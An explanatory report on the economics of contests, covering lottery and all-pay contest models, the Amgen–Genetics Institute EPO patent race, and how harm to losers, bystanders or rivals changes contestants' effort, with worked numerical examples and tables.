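# Contests whose winner harms the losers and bystanders

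## How contests work, and where harm enters

In economics, a contest is a competition in which participants spend effort they cannot recover, and their efforts decide who gets the prize. Lobbying campaigns, lawsuits, wars, elections and research races are all examples. Economists have mostly studied how much the rivals spend and how much of that spending is wasted. In some contests, the victory itself also harms the losing rivals, people who never took part, or everybody, including the winner.

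One example is the race for erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Patients with kidney disease produce too little of it. UNCTAD's *Amgen Inc., v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd., and Genetics Institute, Inc* (2020), a case summary from the UN's trade and development body, describes a race in the 1980s between two American biotechnology companies, Amgen and Genetics Institute, to clone the human gene for EPO. An Amgen scientist isolated the gene first, in 1983, but Genetics Institute got a patent first, in June 1987, on a purified form of the protein. Amgen's shares fell $6.50 to $31.75, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amgen Stock Levels Out After Fall at News of Rival's Patent*. Amgen got its own patent in October and sued the same day.

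In March 1991 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, in *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co., Ltd* (1991), held three of Amgen's patent claims valid and infringed, and all four disputed Genetics Institute claims invalid. The next day Amgen's shares rose $12 to $113, and Genetics Institute's fell $21.75, about 35 percent, to $40.25, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Upholds Amgen’s Patent on Anemia Drug* (1991).

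Part of that fall comes only from missing out on a prize. One analyst had expected the court to leave both patents standing and make the firms share a market that he put at $400 million a year by 1995, so the stock price presumably included some hope of that revenue. But Genetics Institute also ended up worse off than if neither firm had held a valid patent. It could no longer sell its own version of the drug in the United States, as UNCTAD notes, and it took an $11 million charge for damages it might owe Amgen, according to the trade publication BioWorld.

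### The lottery contest

Understanding how such harm affects competition first requires a model of competition without it. In *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, Corchón builds this model from contestants, a prize, the efforts that contestants choose before anyone knows who will win, and a contest success function, which turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. Effort can be money, working hours or soldiers. The model is simplest when effort is measured in the same units as the prize, so that one unit of effort costs one.

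Under the most common rule, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A firm that does 30 percent of the research has a 30 percent chance of winning the patent, just as someone with 30 percent of the tickets has a 30 percent chance of winning a raffle. Economists call this a lottery contest, or a Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980.

Write V for the prize, n for the number of contestants, x for one contestant's effort and X for the total effort of all of them. A contestant who cares only about average gains and losses, and not about risk as such, then expects a payoff of

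V·x/X − x

The first term is the prize times the chance of winning it. The second is the effort, which is gone either way.

How much will each contestant spend? The usual answer is a Nash equilibrium: a set of efforts such that no contestant could do better by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs. To find it, hold the rivals' combined effort, X − x, fixed and ask what one more unit of x brings. It raises the chance of winning by (X − x)/X², which is the derivative of x/X, and it costs one. The contestant goes on spending until the two balance:

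V·(X − x)/X² = 1

This is the first-order condition. The left side shrinks as x grows, so the balance point is a maximum. Rearranging gives x = X − X²/V, and since the right side is the same for everybody, all contestants who spend anything spend the same amount. Total effort is then X = nx. Putting that into the first-order condition gives V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, and so

x = (n − 1)V/n²

No contestant prefers to stay out, because the first unit of effort would return V/X, which is more than it costs since total spending X is always below V. Corchón proves that there is exactly one equilibrium for a wider family of contests that includes this one.

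In a made-up example, two contestants compete for a prize of 100. Each spends 1 × 100/4 = 25 and wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25. Neither can do better by changing its effort alone. If one raises its effort to 35 while the other stays at 25, its chance of winning rises to 58 percent but its expected payoff falls to 23.3. If it cuts its effort to 15 instead, its expected payoff is 22.5.

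Both would be better off if they spent nothing and tossed a coin, which would give each an expected 50. But this is not an equilibrium, because if one spends nothing, the other can win for certain with the smallest positive effort.

As more contestants join, each spends less and expects less, while the total creeps up towards the value of the prize:

| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected payoff of each |
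|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

In general, n contestants competing for a prize worth V spend (n − 1)V/n in total, and each has an expected payoff of V/n². With a hundred contestants and a prize worth 100, the group spends 99. Whether that spending is wasted depends on what it produces. Research may be useful even when the firm that did it loses, while lobbying for a monopoly mostly produces nothing useful.

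The last column also gives a rough idea of how many people will enter. Corchón assumes that people can either enter the contest or do something productive, and that they enter until the two pay the same. With a prize of 100, five people enter if the alternative pays 4, and ten enter if it pays 1.

So far, all contestants have valued the prize equally. When they don't, those who value it more put in more effort, and some may drop out. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), which models workers who choose among several contests on a platform, gives the general formula for these efforts. If two contestants value the prize at 100 and 50, their efforts are 22.2 and 11.1. A third contestant would join them only if it valued the prize at more than 33.3, their combined effort. Unequal values matter when winning harms others, because the harm can give otherwise identical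 rivals different reasons to win.

### Other rules for choosing the winner

The lottery rule is convenient, and there is some support for using it to describe real contests such as patent races. Corchón cites work that derives rules of this type from explicit models of innovation tournaments and patent races. He also reports a result by the economist Stergios Skaperdas, who showed that if a success function has a few certain properties, each contestant's chance of winning must equal its share of the total "impact", where each contestant's impact depends on its own effort.

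One of those properties is debatable. It requires that when a contestant drops out, the others' chances relative to each other stay the same. Corchón's counterexample is a league of three sports teams. Team 1 usually beats Team 2, but Team 3's results against both decide the final standings, and Teams 1 and 2 each win the league half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 always wins. Rivals in real contests may well affect each other unevenly in this way, and the lottery rule doesn't account for it.

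A common variation raises each effort to some power before taking shares. The power measures how much effort counts relative to luck. If one contestant spends 60 and the other 40, the first wins 60 percent of the time with a power of one and 69 percent with a power of two. With a power of one half, effort matters less, and the two equal contestants from the earlier example would spend 12.5 each instead of 25. Another variation adds a constant z to total effort, so that a contestant's chance is x/(X + z). The chance that nobody wins is then z/(X + z), which suits a race for a discovery that may not be possible.

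In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) objected to rules based on the ratio of efforts. Under such rules, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent who makes any, so peace is never an equilibrium. Yet countries do sometimes leave each other alone, and an army that surrenders does not always lose everything. He proposed a rule based on the difference between efforts instead. In his numerical example, again with a prize of 100, neither contestant makes any effort in equilibrium and each expects 50, because a little extra effort no longer turns an even chance into a certain win. The amount of fighting a model predicts therefore depends a good deal on its success function, apart from any harm the winner does. Beviá and Corchón's textbook, *Contests*, covers the ratio and difference rules and a third, the all-pay auction.

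### All-pay and winner-pay auctions

In an all-pay auction, whoever bids the most effort wins for certain, and everyone pays their bid. The lottery contest becomes an all-pay auction when the power on effort grows without limit and luck disappears. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, point out that economists use it to model R&D races, lobbying and competition for promotion.

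An all-pay auction among equals has no equilibrium in fixed bids. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, show this by going through the possibilities:

- If someone bids a positive amount below the highest bid, that bidder loses for certain and would do better to bid zero.
- If there is only one positive bid, the bidder could shave it a little and still win.
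- If several bidders tie at a positive amount, any of them could bid slightly more and take the whole prize.
- If everyone bids zero, a tiny bid wins.

Whatever fixed bids the contestants choose, at least one of them could gain by changing, so they have to bid unpredictably. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each picks a bid at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, and it costs 30 whether it wins or loses. Every other bid in the range also breaks even on average, so neither contestant can gain by favouring one over another.

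The average bid is 50, so the two together spend 100 on average, twice what they would spend in the lottery contest. Each one's expected payoff falls from 25 to zero. With more contestants, each bids less on average, but Hillman and Samet prove that the total still averages V for any number of equal contestants. Baye and colleagues later found that with three or more there are infinitely many other equilibria, in which some contestants often bid zero, but the average total is the same in all of them. This result assumes that nobody minds risk. Hillman and Samet find that cautious contestants spend less than the prize is worth.

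In an ordinary, winner-pay auction, only the winner pays. If two bidders each value a painting at 100, and both know this, they will push the price up to 100. The seller collects the same as the average total in the all-pay auction, but the loser pays nothing.

This difference matters a great deal when losing is dangerous. A bidder in a winner-pay auction who fears a rival's victory can bid high to prevent it, and pays only if the bid wins. A contestant spends the effort either way, and one who loses also misses the prize and suffers the harm from the rival's victory. An auction price also goes to the seller, who can use it, whereas research hours and legal fees are usually gone for good. A bribe is an exception, because the official who receives it can use the money.

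### Two kinds of externality

An externality is an effect on someone else's welfare that the person causing it neither pays for nor gets paid for. The standard example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing.

Every contest already involves some harm, because each contestant's effort lowers the others' chance of winning. In the example with two contestants at 25 each, spending one more unit raises the spender's chance by about one percentage point, which is worth 1, the same as the unit costs. It also lowers the rival's chance by the same amount, a loss of 1 that the spender ignores. Both contestants ignore this loss with every unit they spend, so together they spend 50 on a prize they could have awarded by tossing a coin.

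This report concerns a second kind of externality, which comes from the victory itself. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a loser still cares about the outcome once all the effort is spent. In the standard lottery contest, it doesn't. A loser who spent 25 ends up at −25 whichever rival wins, and even if the organisers cancel the prize. Genetics Institute, by contrast, would have much preferred that the prize be cancelled. Boosey and Brown (2021), in *Contests with Network Externalities*, model a general version, in which a victory helps or hurts every contestant directly linked to the winner in a network.

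The formulas need only a small change to include this harm. Until now, V was the value of winning, and losing was worth zero. If a rival's victory harms a contestant, losing is worth less than zero. Effort depends on the gap between the two outcomes, called the effective prize, so a contestant may fight hard for something it barely wants.

Besides spending more, a contestant can take precaution, or care, which means anything it does that makes a harmful outcome less likely but lowers its chance of winning. For example, a drug company might run safety tests for another six months while its rival files for approval.

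## Harm to rivals, to bystanders and to everyone

A victory can harm the losing rivals, people outside the contest, or all the contestants, including the winner. In a lottery contest, harm to losing rivals makes every contestant spend more. Harm to outsiders does not change spending. Neither does harm that all contestants share equally, as long as somebody is sure to win.

### Harm to the losers

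Suppose that every contestant who doesn't win loses h, on top of missing the prize. A contestant whose effort is x gains V with probability x/X and loses h otherwise, so it expects

V·x/X − h·(1 − x/X) − x

Collecting the terms that contain x/X turns this into

(V + h)·x/X − x − h

This is the payoff from the ordinary lottery contest, with V + h in place of V and an extra −h at the end. The contestant can't do anything about the −h, so it makes no difference to the best choice of effort. Everyone therefore behaves as if they were in a harmless contest for a prize of V + h. Each spends

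x = (n − 1)(V + h)/n²

and expects a payoff of (V + h)/n² − h.

In a made-up example, two contestants compete for a prize of 100, and the loser suffers a harm of 60. Each spends 160/4 = 40 on effort, compared with 25 when losing is harmless. Each has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, which averages to a gain of 20. Subtracting the 40 spent on effort leaves an expected payoff of −20, which is 45 less than in the harmless contest. The expected harm accounts for 30 of the difference and the extra effort for 15.

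Both contestants take part despite an expected payoff of −20 because one who leaves hands the prize to the rival and loses 60 for certain. Yet both would prefer that the contest had never taken place. The same holds for any number of contestants and any size of harm, because the expected payoff from fighting exceeds −h by (V + h)/n², which is always positive.

This depends on the harm reaching people who leave. A defendant who stops paying lawyers still has to obey the judgment, but a politician who fears that the next president will prosecute the defeated candidates can avoid prosecution by not running. If leaving were safe in the example, it would be worth zero, and a contestant who was sure that the rival would fight would prefer to leave. The rival would then get 100 while spending almost nothing.

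Even a small harm to losers can make every contestant's expected payoff negative. This happens once h exceeds V/(n² − 1), which is a third of the prize with two contestants, an eighth with three and about 1 percent with ten. Total effort in equilibrium can also exceed the value of the prize, which never happens in the lottery contest without harm. With ten contestants and a harm of 60 to each loser, each contestant spends 14.4, for a total of 144 on a prize of 100.

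In *Strategically equivalent contests*, Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014) prove a more general result for two contestants. They call two contests strategically equivalent if a contestant's best reply to any effort by the rival is the same in both. When effort costs the same in both contests, only the difference between the values of winning and losing affects these best replies. Two rivals will each spend 40 if the winner gains 160 and the loser gets nothing, if the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 60, or if the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 150. Their expected payoffs are 40, −20 and −110 respectively.

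An observer who sees only the spending therefore can't tell whether the rivals want the prize or dread losing. Asking whether they want the contest cancelled would be more informative, because rivals who expect 40 would object and rivals who expect −110 would welcome it.

Elections give a similar result. Baik, in *Contests with Alternative Public‐Good Prizes*, models donors to two presidential candidates, where a victory brings some donors contracts and favours and harms others. How much each donor gives depends only on the donors' valuation spreads, the differences between what the two outcomes are worth to each of them. A donor who would gain 100 under one president and lose 60 under the other has the same spread as one who would gain 160 under one and nothing under the other. Baik and Jung (2021), in *Contests with multiple alternative prizes*, extend the analysis to contests with several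 possible outcomes that may each help some people and harm others.

All of this assumes that contestants care only about average gains and losses. Chowdhury and Sheremeta warn that their equivalences may not hold for contestants who dislike risk. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing 60 probably doesn't give that loss the same weight as a gain of 60, so the V + h formula may overestimate or underestimate its effort.

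### Harm to bystanders

Now suppose that the victory also harms people outside the contest, and that the total harm to them is B. B doesn't appear in any contestant's payoff, so the first-order condition and everybody's effort are the same as before.

With a bystander harm of 500 in the example, the winner gains 100, the loser loses 60, the two spend 80 on effort, and outsiders lose 500:

100 − 60 − 80 − 500 = −540

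If the bystander harm were 5,000 instead, the total would be −5,040, and each contestant would still spend 40. Without any loser harm, each would spend 25 and the total with a bystander harm of 500 would be −450. (These totals count the effort as gone for good.)

So a harm of 60 to the loser adds 15 to each contestant's effort, while a harm of 5,000 to outsiders doesn't change their effort at all. How hard people fight over a prize is therefore a poor guide to how much the outcome matters to society.

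### Harm to every contestant

Sometimes the winner suffers too. Suppose two companies race to build a product that will bring strict regulation down on the whole industry, whoever builds it. Each contestant, winner or loser, loses D. If somebody always wins, a contestant expects

(x/X)·(V − D) + (1 − x/X)·(−D) − x = V·x/X − x − D

D no longer appears in the part of the payoff that depends on effort. With two contestants and a prize of 100, each still spends 25 and expects a payoff of 25 − D.

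This is true even if D is much bigger than the prize. With a shared harm of 1,000, the winner ends up at 100 − 25 − 1,000 = −925, and both companies still spend 25. Neither can prevent the harm by spending less, because its spending affects only who gets the 100.

D cancels out only if somebody is certain to win and the harm is the same for winners and losers. If everyone might fail, extra effort makes the harm more likely, so D no longer drops out. If the harm differs, the effective prize is V plus the loser's harm minus the winner's harm. For example, if V is 100 and a price war costs the winner 40 and the loser 100, the effective prize is 100 + 100 − 40 = 160. Each firm therefore spends 40, as in the earlier example, although the price war now harms both firms.

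The table shows what happens when a harm of 60 falls on different people in a contest between two rivals for a prize of 100.

| Who loses 60 | Effective prize | Effort of each | Expected payoff of each | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| The loser | 160 | 40 | −20 | −40 |
| Bystanders | 100 | 25 | 25 | −10 |
| Both contestants | 100 | 25 | −35 | −70 |
| The winner alone | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

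A loss of 60 does more damage when it falls on the loser than when it falls on bystanders, because the contestants spend another 30 between them trying to avoid it. When it falls on the winner, they spend 30 less than when it falls on bystanders. This reduction in spending is the basic case for liability rules, which move harm from bystanders to whoever caused it.

### Harm done by the striving itself

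Rivals can also do harm while they compete, as when armies destroy towns before either side has won. Cancelling the prize afterwards would not undo this harm. Choosing the winner by lot at the start would prevent it, but not the harm caused by the victory.

Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, cover both in one formula for two contestants. Say that each unit of the rival's effort costs a contestant a if that contestant wins and b if it loses. The rival's effort then reduces the value of winning by a per unit and the value of losing by b per unit, so it shrinks the effective prize by a − b per unit. Two equal contestants each spend a quarter of the effective prize, which gives

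x = (V + h)/(4 + a − b)

With a prize of 100 and no harm from the victory itself:

- If the rival's effort costs winners and losers the same, say 0.5 per unit, each contestant still spends 25. The expected payoff falls from 25 to 12.5.
- If it costs only the winner, at 1 per unit, each spends 20. This could describe a patent race in which a rival's spending makes the patent less valuable.
- If it costs only the loser, at 1 per unit, each spends 33.3 and expects nothing.

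Harm makes people compete harder if it falls more heavily on losers, and less hard if it falls more heavily on winners. If it falls equally on both, it leaves them worse off without changing how hard they compete.

Their treatment of war, which they take from an earlier model, is less intuitive. Two countries each divide their resources between fighting and everything else. The winner takes whatever both sides have left, except for a fraction that the war destroys. In this model, the size of that fraction has no effect on military spending. If each country starts with 100, each spends 50 on fighting whether the war destroys a tenth of the remainder or nine tenths. Destruction makes victory less valuable, but it reduces the value of resources kept out of the fighting by the same fraction, because a country keeps those only if it wins. If the war destroys half of what is left, each country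 ends up with 25 on average, compared with 100 under peace.

Some rules that seem likely to make a contest less intense also have no effect. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014) compare ordinary litigation, where each side pays its own lawyers, with a system where the winner pays for both. Paying the loser's bill makes winning less attractive, but a litigant who loses pays nothing, so spending on lawyers is cheaper. In a lottery contest, these effects cancel out exactly. With 100 at stake, each side spends 25 and has an expected net gain of 25 under either system.

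Other models also cover such effects in contests where the highest effort always wins. *Contests with rank-order spillovers* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2012) provides a general framework for two equal contestants when the effects depend on who ranks first. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) covers unequal contestants. In one example, two lobbyists give money to the same candidate. Each donation makes the candidate more likely to win office, which makes the candidate's favour worth more to the other lobbyist as well. Betto and Thomas find that when effort changes the value of the prize, a contestant with higher costs sometimes does better than its rival, so it is risky to help an underdog by cutting its costs.

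Effort can also help or harm outsiders. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, studies scientists who compete for research money. Critics of these competitions say that writing applications wastes time and that funders should draw lots instead. Myers adds to the standard model a benefit or harm to society from each unit of effort. This doesn't change the scientists' behaviour, because it isn't part of their payoff. But the competition is better than the lottery if each unit of effort benefits society more than it burdens the scientist.

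With two contestants and a prize of 100, awarding the prize by lottery produces a total value of 100. A contest in which the two exert 50 units of effort in total produces 100 − 50 − 25 = 25 if each unit harms outsiders by 0.5. If each unit instead benefits outsiders by 1.5, the contest produces 100 − 50 + 75 = 125.

Myers has some evidence on whether real grant applications are useful, from a survey of 2,640 professors at American universities. They expected to spend about seven hours a week on fundraising. Those who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not plan to spend significantly less on research, once Myers allowed for how much funding they expected. Those who planned more teaching and administration did plan less research. This fits the idea that writing an application involves some real science, but the hours are the professors' own forecasts, and only about 3 percent of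 the people invited completed the survey.

Harm to the loser can also increase the harm to outsiders, because rivals who fear each other's victory put more effort into winning. Suppose each unit of effort harms outsiders by 0.5. A loser harm of 60 raises the contestants' combined effort from 50 to 80, which raises the harm to outsiders from 25 to 40, even if the victory itself doesn't affect them.

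### Conscience, reputation and protest

The result that bystander harm leaves effort unchanged depends on three assumptions, none of which is always true: the contestants don't care about outsiders, they don't expect to pay for the harm, and outsiders can't do anything about it.

Many owners and managers care what happens to other people. Suppose that both contestants do, and that a bystander harm of 500 feels to each of them like a loss of 50. They still spend 25 each. If somebody is going to win anyway, the bystanders suffer whoever it is, so each contestant feels the loss of 50 whether they win or lose, and it cancels out of the decision about how much to spend, as other shared harms do.

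Conscience reduces effort only if contestants mind doing the harm themselves more than they mind it happening. A victory is then worth only 50 to each of them, and each spends 12.5. If only one of them feels this way, that contestant spends 11.1 and wins a third of the time, while the other spends 22.2. The outsiders lose 500 whoever wins.

Concern for others can even make things worse. Suppose each contestant believes that its own victory would harm outsiders by 300 and its rival's would harm them by 500, and feels a tenth of that harm. Winning is then worth 100 − 30 = 70, and losing is worth −50. The effective prize is the difference, 120, and each spends 30. Both may sincerely think they are the responsible one, though at most one can be right. Concern for others probably does more good by making contestants take more precaution than by making them compete less.

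The next objection, that companies that hurt people get a bad name and lose money, is often true, but it depends on whom they hurt. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied the share prices of firms that British financial regulators had penalised. The regulators announce each case only once, with the full penalty, which makes it easier to separate the cost of the fine from the loss of reputation. The reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the firm had harmed its customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it had harmed third parties. In an earlier version of the study, Armour and colleagues reported that share prices, if anything, rose slightly when regulators announced a fine for harming third parties.

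Pollution looks similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation explains little of them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this and found the same result with more recent data.

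This makes sense if misconduct damages a firm's reputation mainly by making the people who deal with it worry that they will be next. A bank's customers have more reason to leave if it cheats customers than if it cheats strangers, and bystanders have no business to take away. These studies cover only offences that regulators discovered and punished, so they don't prove that harming strangers never damages a reputation. But they suggest that contestants lose money for harming bystanders mainly when the law makes them pay. A column on the economics site VoxEU about the British study concludes that regulators should set much higher penalties for wrongs to third parties than for wrongs to customers and investors.

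The last objection is that victims can fight back. Some bystanders are also customers, and most are voters. If angry customers would cost the winner 20 in lost sales, the prize falls from 100 to 80, and each contestant spends 20 instead of 25. But if customers turn against the whole industry, both contestants lose those sales whoever wins, and effort goes back to 25. So a boycott reduces effort only if it singles out the winner.

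Outsiders could also buy the contestants off. When losing is harmless, each of the two contestants expects only 25, so people who stand to lose 500 would come out far ahead by paying them a total of 50 to call off the contest. In practice, the outsiders would have to find each other, agree on who pays, and make sure the payment doesn't attract a new pair of contestants who also want 50 to go away.

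### Prizes that some of the winners do not want

The division into rivals and bystanders fits an airport poorly. Several regions may compete to host it for the jobs, but some residents of the winning region will mostly get noise and traffic. The victory harms them even though they belong to the winning side, and unlike the bystanders in the basic model, they can try to prevent the victory.

Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, model two such regions. Each resident can spend effort to help their own region win or to sabotage its bid. Suppose one unit of sabotage cancels one unit of help, and the keenest supporter in each region would gain 100 from a win. Without sabotage, the two keenest supporters spend 25 each, and the other supporters free-ride.

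For a resident who would suffer from the airport, each unit of sabotage achieves more than the one before. Cutting the region's effort from 25 to 24 lowers its chance of winning only from 50 to 49 percent, while cutting it from 1 to 0 lowers the chance from about 4 percent to zero. The resident will therefore either do nothing or use 25 units of sabotage to cancel the bid completely. Cancelling it removes a 50 percent chance of the harm, which is worth 25 only if the harm is at least 50.

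So if nobody in either region would lose more than 50, no one resists, however many victims there are. A thousand residents who would each lose 40 would lose 40,000 altogether, yet none of them acts, and the region keeps bidding for the sake of one person's 100. In this model, the premise that outsiders don't act can hold even when they are able to, as long as each of them would lose little.

If the harm is much greater, so that the worst-affected resident of each region would lose 200, the supporters give up, and the two worst-affected residents each spend 50 trying to make their own region lose. Together they spend 100, and one region still gets the airport. When the worst losses are between 50 and 200 in both regions, there is no equilibrium in fixed efforts.

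People who don't want their side to win the prize might prefer to help the other side instead of sabotaging their own. Baik (2023), in *Contests between Two Groups for a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, studies this case using the example of two towns competing for a housing development. Residents who want the development support their own town's bid, and residents who don't want it support the other town's. If supporters' efforts are equally effective, only the person with the most at stake in each bid contributes, so the whole contest has just two contributors.

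They may even be neighbours. Suppose the keenest supporter in each town would gain 100 if the houses were built there, while the worst-affected resident would lose 150 in the first town and 40 in the second. The second town's supporter has less at stake than the first town's opponent and leaves the work to that opponent. Nobody in the second town spends anything. The first town's supporter spends 24 to bring the houses in, the opponent spends 36 to send them away, and the first town wins 40 percent of the time.

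In reality, more than two people campaign about airports and housing. The models get such an extreme result partly because they assume that each unit of effort is equally tiring, however much a person has already done. If campaigning became more tiring the more a person did, more people would share the work. The models also assume that everyone acts alone. If an association could unite the thousand residents who each lose 40, they would have 40,000 at stake, easily enough to make sabotaging their region's bid worthwhile. The airport would then probably go to the other region, where the residents might be less well organised.

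## When it matters which rival wins

So far, a losing contestant has suffered the same harm whichever rival won. With three or more contestants, this is often unrealistic. A politician in a leadership election may not mind losing to a friend but dread losing to an enemy. Economists call such an effect an identity-dependent externality, because it depends on who wins.

Linster (1993), in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, replaced the single prize with a list of values for each contestant, one for every possible winner. In a contest between three, contestant 1 values its own victory at v₁₁, a victory by contestant 2 at v₁₂, and a victory by contestant 3 at v₁₃. A negative v₁₂ or v₁₃ means that the rival's victory harms contestant 1, and a positive one means that contestant 1 benefits from it.

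### How much each contestant spends

Under the lottery rule, contestant 1 expects

(v₁₁·x₁ + v₁₂·x₂ + v₁₃·x₃)/X − x₁

One more unit of effort adds v₁₁/X to this. It also increases X, which shrinks the whole first term, and it costs one. In equilibrium these effects balance. Multiplying through by X gives

v₁₁ − (v₁₁·p₁ + v₁₂·p₂ + v₁₃·p₃) = X

where p₁ = x₁/X is contestant 1's chance of winning, and p₂ and p₃ are its rivals' chances. The bracket is contestant 1's expected value over all possible winners, before subtracting the cost of its effort. So for every contestant who competes, the value of its own win minus its expected value over all winners equals total effort. A contestant stays out if the left side is no bigger than X when it spends nothing.

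The equations are linear in the chances of winning, so they are easier to solve than they look. With three active contestants, there are three equations, plus a fourth requiring the chances to add up to one. We can solve these four equations for the three chances and X. Each contestant's effort is its chance times X.

The ordinary lottery contest is the special case in which each contestant gets V from winning and nothing if anyone else wins. The condition becomes V·(1 − p) = X, so everyone has the same chance, 1/n, and total effort is V(n − 1)/n, as before.

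Linster's model also includes a contest that Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg studied in 1990, in which groups compete for a public good, something that benefits every member of the winning group. Suppose 50 steelmakers would each gain 100 from a tariff, and one importer would gain 100 from keeping trade free. Any steelmaker's lobbying helps all of them. If P is the chance that the tariff passes, the condition is 100·(1 − P) = X for a steelmaker and 100·P = X for the importer, so P is one half and X is 50.

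So the 50 steelmakers together spend 25, the same as the lone importer. The equations don't determine how they split the 25. If all 51 companies were competing for a prize that only one of them could enjoy, they would spend 98 in total. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* shows more generally that total spending on contests over public goods is less than the average contender's stake.

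### Two enemies and a harmless rival

Suppose three firms are competing for a patent worth 100 to each of them. Firms 1 and 3 already sell competing products, so if either gets the patent, the other loses 50 in existing sales. Firm 2 is in a different business, so its victory harms nobody and it isn't harmed if another firm wins.

Firms 1 and 3 are in the same position, so each has the same chance p, which leaves firm 2 with 1 − 2p. The conditions are:

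- For firm 1, 100 − (100p − 50p) = X, so X = 100 − 50p.
- For firm 2, 100 − 100·(1 − 2p) = X, so X = 200p.

Together these give p = 0.4 and X = 80. Firms 1 and 3 spend 32 each and firm 2 spends 16. Without the harm, each firm would spend 22.2, for a total of 66.7.

*Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) gives Linster's general solution for this kind of contest. If a victory by firm 1 or firm 3 is worth γ times the prize to the other, each of them spends 2V/(3 + γ)², and firm 2 spends (1 + γ) times as much as either. In the paper, the two firms benefit from each other's victories, but the formulas also work for harm, with a negative γ. The table shows how the three firms fare as γ changes.

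| If firm 1 or 3 wins, the other | Effort of firms 1 and 3 (each) | Effort of firm 2 | Total effort | Firm 2's chance | Expected payoff of firms 1 and 3 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gains 50 | 16.3 | 24.5 | 57.1 | 43% | 26.5 |
| is unaffected | 22.2 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33% | 11.1 |
| loses 50 | 32 | 16 | 80 | 20% | −12 |
| loses 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0% | −50 |

The harmless firm, firm 2, does so badly because it has less reason to win, although the patent itself is worth the same to all three firms. Klose and Kovenock define a contestant's "reach" against a rival as the most it would pay to win rather than let that rival win. Firm 1's reach is 150 against firm 3 and 100 against firm 2. When firm 1 loses, firm 3 wins two times out of three, so firm 1's effective prize is the weighted average, 133.3. Firm 2's reach is 100 against both rivals, so its effective prize is 100.

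The effective prize now depends partly on the contestants' own efforts. If all three firms spent the same, firms 1 and 3 would each have an effective prize of 125. That would lead them to spend more than firm 2, making each more likely to lose to the other. Their effective prizes would then rise further, until those prizes reached 133.3.

The feud hurts firm 2, which has no part in it. Firm 2's expected payoff falls from 11.1 to 4 because its rivals spend more. The outcome is also bad for the three firms as a group, because firm 2 is the least likely winner. Its victory is worth 100 to them in total, while a victory by either of the others is worth only 50.

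Firms 1 and 3 would gain a lot from a truce. If they could agree to act as one, a victory by either would be worth 100 − 50 = 50 to the pair. They would spend 11.1 between them instead of 64, and firm 2 would win two thirds of the time. Their joint expected payoff would rise from −24 to 5.6. (In practice, competition authorities may have views about two companies agreeing not to compete for a patent.)

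Once the harm reaches 100, firm 2 gives up completely, leaving only two firms competing. If the highest effort always won, firm 2 would give up however small the harm was.

### Harm and the decision to compete

As before, a firm facing great harm from its rivals doesn't escape it by giving up if the harm also reaches those who leave. Sela and Yeshayahu (2022), in *Contests with identity-dependent externalities*, study lottery contests between two types of player. They find that harm from losing can only encourage the players who suffer it to take part, but can drive out players of the other type, as happened to firm 2.

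Suppose two contestants value a prize at 100 and a third values it at 40. The third stays out because 40 is less than the 50 the first two spend in total.

Now suppose that the third contestant would also lose 20 if either of the others won. Its effective prize becomes 60, which is more than 50, so it joins. In equilibrium it spends about 5 and wins 9 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is −19.5, which is slightly better than the −20 it would get by staying out, but much worse than the zero it had when losing was harmless. Its entry also lowers the expected payoff of each of the other two from 25 to 20.7.

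Auctions can work differently, because a bidder who fears the winner sometimes does better by staying away.

### Friends, enemies and free riding

The effects reverse when a contestant benefits from a rival's victory. The contestant has less reason to win if such a friend might win instead, so it spends less and relies partly on the friend's effort, which is called free riding. In the top row of the table, firms 1 and 3 each gain 50 if the other wins, and together they spend 32.7, about half as much as when they are enemies. Firm 2, which has no friends, now spends the most and is more likely to win than either of the others.

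More complicated patterns of friendship and enmity are easier to draw as a network. Boosey and Brown, in *Network-Dependent Externalities in Contests*, consider six contestants in a circle, where each victory affects only the winner's two neighbours. Say that each neighbour gains α times the prize, so that a negative α means harm. With a prize of 1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone spends

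x = (5 − 2α)/36

The 5 is the number of rivals each contestant has, and the 2 is the number of those rivals who are neighbours. With a prize of 100, each contestant spends 13.9 if a victory has no effect on the winner's neighbours, 16.7 if it costs each neighbour 50, and 11.1 if it brings each neighbour 50.

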